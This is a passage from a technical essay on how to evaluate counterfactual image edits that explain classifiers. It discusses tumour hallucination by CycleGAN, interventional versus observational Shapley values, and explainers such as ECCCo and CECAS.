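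Weak correlations do less harm individually. With a correlation of ρ, the correct edit has a squared distance of 4ρ², while the squared distance between the two real groups is 4 + 4ρ². If the margin is 10% of the squared distance between the real groups, the correct edit passes when ρ is below one third. But real images have many unused features, whose contributions add up. With ten of them, each correlated with a at only 0.3 and otherwise independent, the correct edit's squared distance is 3.6, or 47% of that between the real groups.

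### Generators that add and remove tumours

The same problem arises when a generator is trained to match a set of real images. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, tested this on simulated brain scans. Their networks translated FLAIR MRI images into T1 images, which show the same tissue with different contrast. A correct translation neither removes nor adds a tumour.

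They had 1,700 image slices, half of them with tumours, and used 1,400 for training and 300 for testing. They trained three kinds of network: CycleGAN, a conditional GAN whose discriminator receives each translation together with its original, and a network that only minimises pixel error. They trained each kind 11 times, varying the share of T1 training images with tumours from 0% to 100%, which gave 33 networks. They then used a separate classifier, which was right about 80% of the time, to check each translated test image for a tumour.

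The classifier labelled more of CycleGAN's translations as having tumours as the share of T1 training images with tumours rose. CycleGAN tended to remove tumours when those images were all healthy and to add them when they all had tumours. The classifier made many mistakes, but it was used for all the networks, so its mistakes alone are unlikely to explain the trend. The conditional GAN gave steadier results, although its pixel error still varied with the share of tumours. The network without a GAN was the least affected, except when it had to translate tumours after training on none.

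The comparison between methods is not entirely even, because only CycleGAN trained on mismatched sets of images. Half of its FLAIR training images were always healthy, whatever the T1 images showed, while the other two networks trained on matching pairs.

Tumours appeared in 53% of the test slices, so a correct translator would also produce them in about half of its images. That translator would fail a comparison with a reference set of healthy T1 images, and one that removed every tumour would do better. CycleGAN must also be able to turn its translation back into the original, much like the self-consistency requirement of 2020, but this didn't prevent it from removing tumours. Cohen and colleagues point out that a network can hide information in the translated image and use it to reconstruct the original.

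These networks translated scans and didn't explain a classifier. But the 2020 explainer also has a discriminator, which compares its edits with real images in the target output range. If pacemakers are rare in that range, training can push the generator to remove them whether or not the classifier uses them.

### The smile classifier and gender

In a 2020 experiment, Singla and colleagues trained one smile classifier on photographs in which only men smiled and another on photographs balanced by gender. They then counted how often a separate gender classifier labeled an edit as a different gender from its query image.

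For the biased classifier, this happened in 12% of the edits that raised the output and 35% of those that lowered it. For the balanced classifier, the figures were 7% and 8%, which serve as a baseline because they include accidental changes by the generator and mistakes by the gender classifier. The biased classifier's rates are 5 and 27 percentage points above this baseline, so most of the evidence comes from edits that reduce a smile.

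If both explainers were trained on the same photographs, the difference probably comes from the classifiers. But if the biased classifier's explainer was trained on the photographs in which only men smiled, its generator could have learned the link between smiling and gender from those photographs instead of from the classifier. Singla and colleagues acknowledge this risk, citing Cohen and colleagues, who say that a GAN trained on biased data reproduces the bias.

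Even with the same training photographs, the edits wouldn't show which features the classifier uses. Suppose it responds to smiles and beards but nothing else connected with gender. The real photographs with high outputs would then be mostly of men, and a generator imitating them might also change the hair and the jaw. The experiment can support the conclusion that the classifier responds to something associated with gender, but not that it responds to everything the edits change.

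### A dataset where the correct edit can pass

In FakeMNIST, a white dot in the corner encodes the label, so researchers know exactly which pixels depend on the label. *ECINN* (2021), which introduced the dataset, puts them at less than 2% of the image. A correct edit moves the dot and leaves the digit unchanged.

Hvilshøj and colleagues tested three explainers on this dataset.

| Explainer | Decisions flipped | Fréchet distance | Accepted by second classifier |
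|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 68% | 252.5 | 88% |
| Search guided by typical examples | 84% | 310.0 | 56% |
| Invertible network | 100% | 0.12 | 99.98% |

The invertible network, which changes only the dot, has a distance of almost 0. It can do so well because the labels are random, so every label has the same mix of digits. This meets the general condition that the unused features have the same distribution in every group.

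FakeMNIST therefore shows that a correct edit can pass when the used and unused features are independent, but it doesn't test what happens when they are correlated. To test that, researchers could keep the classifier trained on random labels, which has no reason to use the digit, but train and test the explainers on images in which the dot and the digit usually agree. Moving only the dot would still be correct, but most real images with the new dot would now show a different digit. An explainer that changed both would score better, even though researchers would know its edit was wrong.

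### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should preserve the way features occur together or isolate the features the model uses. They have discussed this most thoroughly for Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its features. The method adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each feature with its average effect on the expected output.

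Calculating this requires an assumption about the features that haven't yet been added. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two options. Interventional Shapley values fill in the missing features without regard to the known ones, which breaks the correlations between them. Observational (or conditional) Shapley values fill in what one would expect given the known features.

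The two-feature example shows the difference. Suppose the model's score is simply a, and an image has a = 1 and b = 1. With the interventional method, a gets a credit of 1 and b gets 0. With the observational method, it matters which feature comes first:

- If a comes first, it raises the expected score from 0 to 1, and b then adds nothing.
- If b comes first, it raises the expected score to 0.8, because images with b = 1 have an average a of 0.8. Then a adds the remaining 0.2.

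Averaging the two orders gives a a credit of 0.6 and b a credit of 0.4, although the model never uses b.

Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The observational method also gave credit to body mass index, which wasn't an input to the model. They note that this can help detect bias, because a model that excludes a sensitive feature may still depend on it through features correlated with it.

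They argue that the right method depends on the purpose. For a rejected loan applicant, they prefer the interventional method, because the applicant wants to know how the bank's model works. In their test, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk of default much more. However, the test changes each feature without adjusting the others, as the interventional method does, so that method's advantage is hardly surprising. The test also doesn't show that a real applicant could change one feature alone.

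Chen and colleagues prefer the observational method for scientific discovery. They used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Their model tended to use one gene from each correlated group, and the observational method recovered more of the 40 genes by sharing credit within the groups. But the interventional method gave similar results with a different model, which spreads its weights over correlated genes. That model took seconds to train, whereas the observational calculation took six hours.

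*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes an ongoing debate over whether to use the interventional or the conditional method, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice controversial. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarises the opposing arguments. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional method for almost every purpose because the conditional one treats association as causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland reject the interventional method for risk management because it tests models on combinations of features that never occur, which can give strongly correlated features implausibly large credits.

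When an edit is meant to explain a classifier, the case for changing only the features the classifier uses seems stronger. A doctor who sees a pacemaker disappear will assume that the classifier responds to pacemakers. Chen and colleagues also think that being true to the model is the best choice for most explanations. But the objection about impossible combinations still applies to edits that isolate one feature.

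Chen and colleagues suggest rewriting a model in terms of independent factors, for which both methods give the same answer. In the two-feature example, a and b − 0.8a are independent. But changing a while holding b − 0.8a fixed also moves b by 1.6, which is the same misleading edit as before. The factors b and a − 0.8b are also independent, and using them would give b a credit of 0.8 for the image with a = b = 1. Independence alone therefore doesn't show which feature the model uses.

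### Faithful and plausible edits

Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, address the same disagreement in counterfactual edits. They call an edit plausible if it could have come from the real distribution of the target class, and faithful if it could have come from the distribution the classifier has learned for that class. This differs from the other sense of "faithful", which is that an edit changes the features the classifier uses.

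In one example, three explainers edit a handwritten nine so that a classifier gives it a high probability of being a seven. One edit is almost indistinguishable from the original nine, another looks adversarial, and the third, by REVISE, looks much more like a real seven. Altmeyer and colleagues argue that the most convincing picture isn't necessarily the best explanation, because REVISE relies on a separate generative model to determine what a seven looks like.

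The paper that introduced the explainer ECCCo estimates what a classifier has learned by starting from random inputs and repeatedly adjusting them to raise the classifier's score for the target class, adding some noise each time. An edit's unfaithfulness is its average distance from the resulting samples, and its implausibility is its average distance from real examples of the target class. ECCCo looks for an edit that stays close to the original input, has a high score for the target class and leaves the classifier with little uncertainty. It doesn't use a separate generative model.

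The table compares ECCCo with REVISE and a plain gradient search. Lower values are better in both columns. Joint energy models are classifiers that are also trained to generate examples of each class.

| Data and classifier | Explainer | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing data, ordinary networks | Gradient search | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Housing data, ordinary networks | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
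| Housing data, ordinary networks | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Housing data, joint energy models | Gradient search | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| Housing data, joint energy models | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Housing data, joint energy models | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Digits, ordinary network | Gradient search | 0.247 | 0.344 |
| Digits, ordinary network | REVISE | 0.248 | 0.301 |
| Digits, ordinary network | ECCCo | 0.243 | 0.420 |

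On the housing data, the conflict between the two goals nearly disappears when the classifier has learned what real examples look like. Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that ECCCo's edits are plausible only when the classifier has learned this. An implausible edit therefore suggests a problem with the classifier, which using a generative model would hide.

The evidence from images is weaker. On digits, ECCCo's unfaithfulness is only about 2% lower than REVISE's, while its implausibility is 40% higher. ECCCo also has an advantage on the unfaithfulness measure, because its search raises the same class score used to generate the comparison samples.

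This measure also wouldn't identify the correct edit in the two-feature example. The classifier ignores b, so adjusting the samples to raise its score doesn't push b in either direction. If the random starting values centre on 0, the samples lie as close to b = −0.8 as to b = 0.8. An edit that leaves b at −0.8 and one that raises it to 0.8 would therefore be equally faithful by this measure.

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) take almost the opposite position in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*. They want edits to change only the causes of a label, even if the classifier also relies on features that merely accompany it. Their explainer, CECAS, uses an autoencoder to separate the two kinds of feature within the classifier's internal representation, and penalises edits that change the accompanying ones.

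This can make edits more plausible while hiding how the classifier makes its decisions. In one example from Qiao and colleagues, ACE puts dark patches on women's chins to make a classifier label the women as old. The researchers treat the patches as a fault and attribute them to the association between beards and age among men. But if the classifier uses dark chins to predict age, the patches correctly reveal a flaw in it, and CECAS would remove that evidence.

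When Qiao and colleagues strengthened the penalty on a smile task, the flip rate fell steadily, and they infer that many of the earlier flips had relied on shortcuts. That may be right, but almost any added restriction makes a decision harder to flip. Penalising an equally large set of randomly chosen features would show how much of the fall comes from restriction alone.

### Matching the reference set on the unused feature

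If researchers know that the classifier ignores b, they can choose real images with a = +1 but the same values of b as the query images. The correct edit then has a distance of 0, and the edit that also raises b has a distance of 2.56, so the comparison ranks them correctly.

Enough such images are hard to find. At a = +1, b has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so −0.8 is 2.7 standard deviations below the mean. Only about 4 in 1,000 real images have a b that low or lower, compared with half of the correct edits. A matched reference set of 1,000 images needs 500 images with b at or below −0.8, which means searching roughly 130,000 real images at a = +1. The lowest 2% of the edits have a b below about −2, and only about one real image in 650,000 has a b that low.

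Pacemakers are easier to match. Suppose 20% of the query X-rays show a pacemaker, compared with 5% of 10,000 real X-rays with low outputs. Combining the 500 real low-output X-rays that show pacemakers with 2,000 that don't gives a reference set with the same 20% share as the query X-rays.

Matching also requires researchers to know in advance which features the edit should leave alone. If the classifier does use pacemakers, the correct edit removes them and would score poorly against a reference set in which 20% of images show pacemakers. To choose the right reference set, researchers would already need to know whether the classifier uses pacemakers, which is what the explanation was meant to establish.

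### Editing only part of the image

Another remedy is to keep the explainer from changing most of the image. Sobieski and colleagues show an existing method turning a jay into a bulbul, another bird. The edit changes the head, the feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption, so a viewer can't tell which change mattered. Their own method changes only a chosen region, filling it in with a diffusion-type model guided by the classifier. Changing either the head or the body alone flips the decision.

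They can choose the region in three ways:

- An attribution method estimates how much each pixel matters, and the program selects the squares of a grid with the highest totals.
- A segmentation model finds an object from a description such as "zebra".
- A person paints over the region by hand.

Sobieski and colleagues claim that this permits causal conclusions about the classifier. The claim is sound for the region as a whole, because if the rest of the image is identical, something inside the region must have changed the output. But a region can contain several correlated features. When the bird's head changes, its beak, colour and crest may all change together, and the edit doesn't separate their effects.

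A successful edit also doesn't prove that the edited region was important to the original decision. A further experiment used randomly chosen irregular regions, which often missed the pixels that mattered most to the classifier. Editing 10% to 20% of the image still flipped 88% to 97% of decisions, depending on the task, and editing 20% to 30% flipped 92% to 99.6%. The explainer can add features of the new class almost anywhere, so a flip shows only that the edit was enough to change the decision.

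Restricting an edit to a whole object may also worsen its realism score. When Sobieski and colleagues limited their edits to the animal itself, FID was higher in all three tasks than with automatically chosen regions covering 30% of the image. For zebras and sorrel horses, it was 32.8 versus 13.0. The researchers attribute the increase mainly to larger changes in complex objects, and partly to fewer images. Output matching could worsen the score further, because a zebra turned into a horse still stands on a savannah, and few photographs of sorrel horses are taken there.

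### Changing one feature at a time

A more direct test changes a and b separately and reads the classifier's output each time. The table gives invented outputs for three classifiers.

| Image | Uses only a | Uses only b | Needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query image | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Only a changed | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Only b changed | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Both changed | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The bottom row is the same for all three classifiers, so a realistic edit that changes both features can't distinguish them. The images in the middle rows can, but they contain unusual combinations of features. Supporters of the observational approach could fairly object that a classifier's response to these images may not reflect its ordinary behaviour.

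Smaller steps reduce this problem. If a rises only from −1 to −0.5 and b stays the same, b is typically 0.67 standard deviations from its usual value for the new a, instead of 2.7. The output will also change less, so researchers would need to average the change over many images to separate a real trend from local fluctuations.

The test also requires a tool that can change one feature alone. A generator trained on images in which a and b are correlated may change b whenever it changes a, as the tumour experiments suggest. Researchers therefore need to measure both features after each edit, for example with separate classifiers like those used to compute the Label Variation Score.

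### Tests from causal image models

Correlation alone doesn't determine what would happen to b if a changed in the world. If a causes b, raising a by 2 should raise b by 1.6. If b causes a, or a third factor causes both, b should stay the same. All three cases can produce a correlation of 0.8, so comparing image sets can't distinguish them.

Causal image models start from a diagram of which features cause which. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues, 2024) compares several such models on synthetic digits, faces and brain scans. To edit an image, a model first infers the hidden details that, together with the known features, produced it. The model then sets the chosen feature to its new value and recomputes everything that depends on that feature, keeping the hidden details fixed. In the synthetic digits, thickness is one of the causes of brightness,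 so making a stroke thicker also changes its brightness.

Melistas and colleagues use four kinds of test:

- **Composition** measures how well the model reproduces an image when no feature changes, after one pass and after ten.
- **Effectiveness** uses separately trained predictors to check whether the features have their intended values after the edit.
- **Realism** is measured with FID.
- **Minimality** checks in a compressed representation that the edit has moved far enough from the old class, but no farther than it needs to.

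Composition is a useful control for damage done by the generator, and resembles the requirement that a shift of zero should change nothing. But a model can reproduce every image perfectly when no edit is requested and still change b whenever it is asked to change a.

Effectiveness can detect that unwanted change if a predictor measures b. But the predictors also learn from correlated data. A predictor of a might rely partly on b, so it would underestimate the change in a when an edit correctly leaves b alone. Checking the predictors on images with unusual combinations of a and b would reveal this, if enough such images exist.

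The causal models also make two strong assumptions, that researchers know the causal diagram and that no hidden factor influences two of the features. The people who make a dataset of synthetic digits can guarantee both. In chest X-rays, age, illness and treatment affect the image in so many ways that a complete diagram would be hard to defend.

Melistas and colleagues point out that explaining a classifier is a different task from modeling causes, even if the causal model is perfect. In one of their examples, an edit changes a bearded man's gender but leaves the beard. They consider this a failure because their diagram makes gender a cause of beards. But if a gender classifier ignores beards, an edit that faithfully explains it should leave the beard in place.
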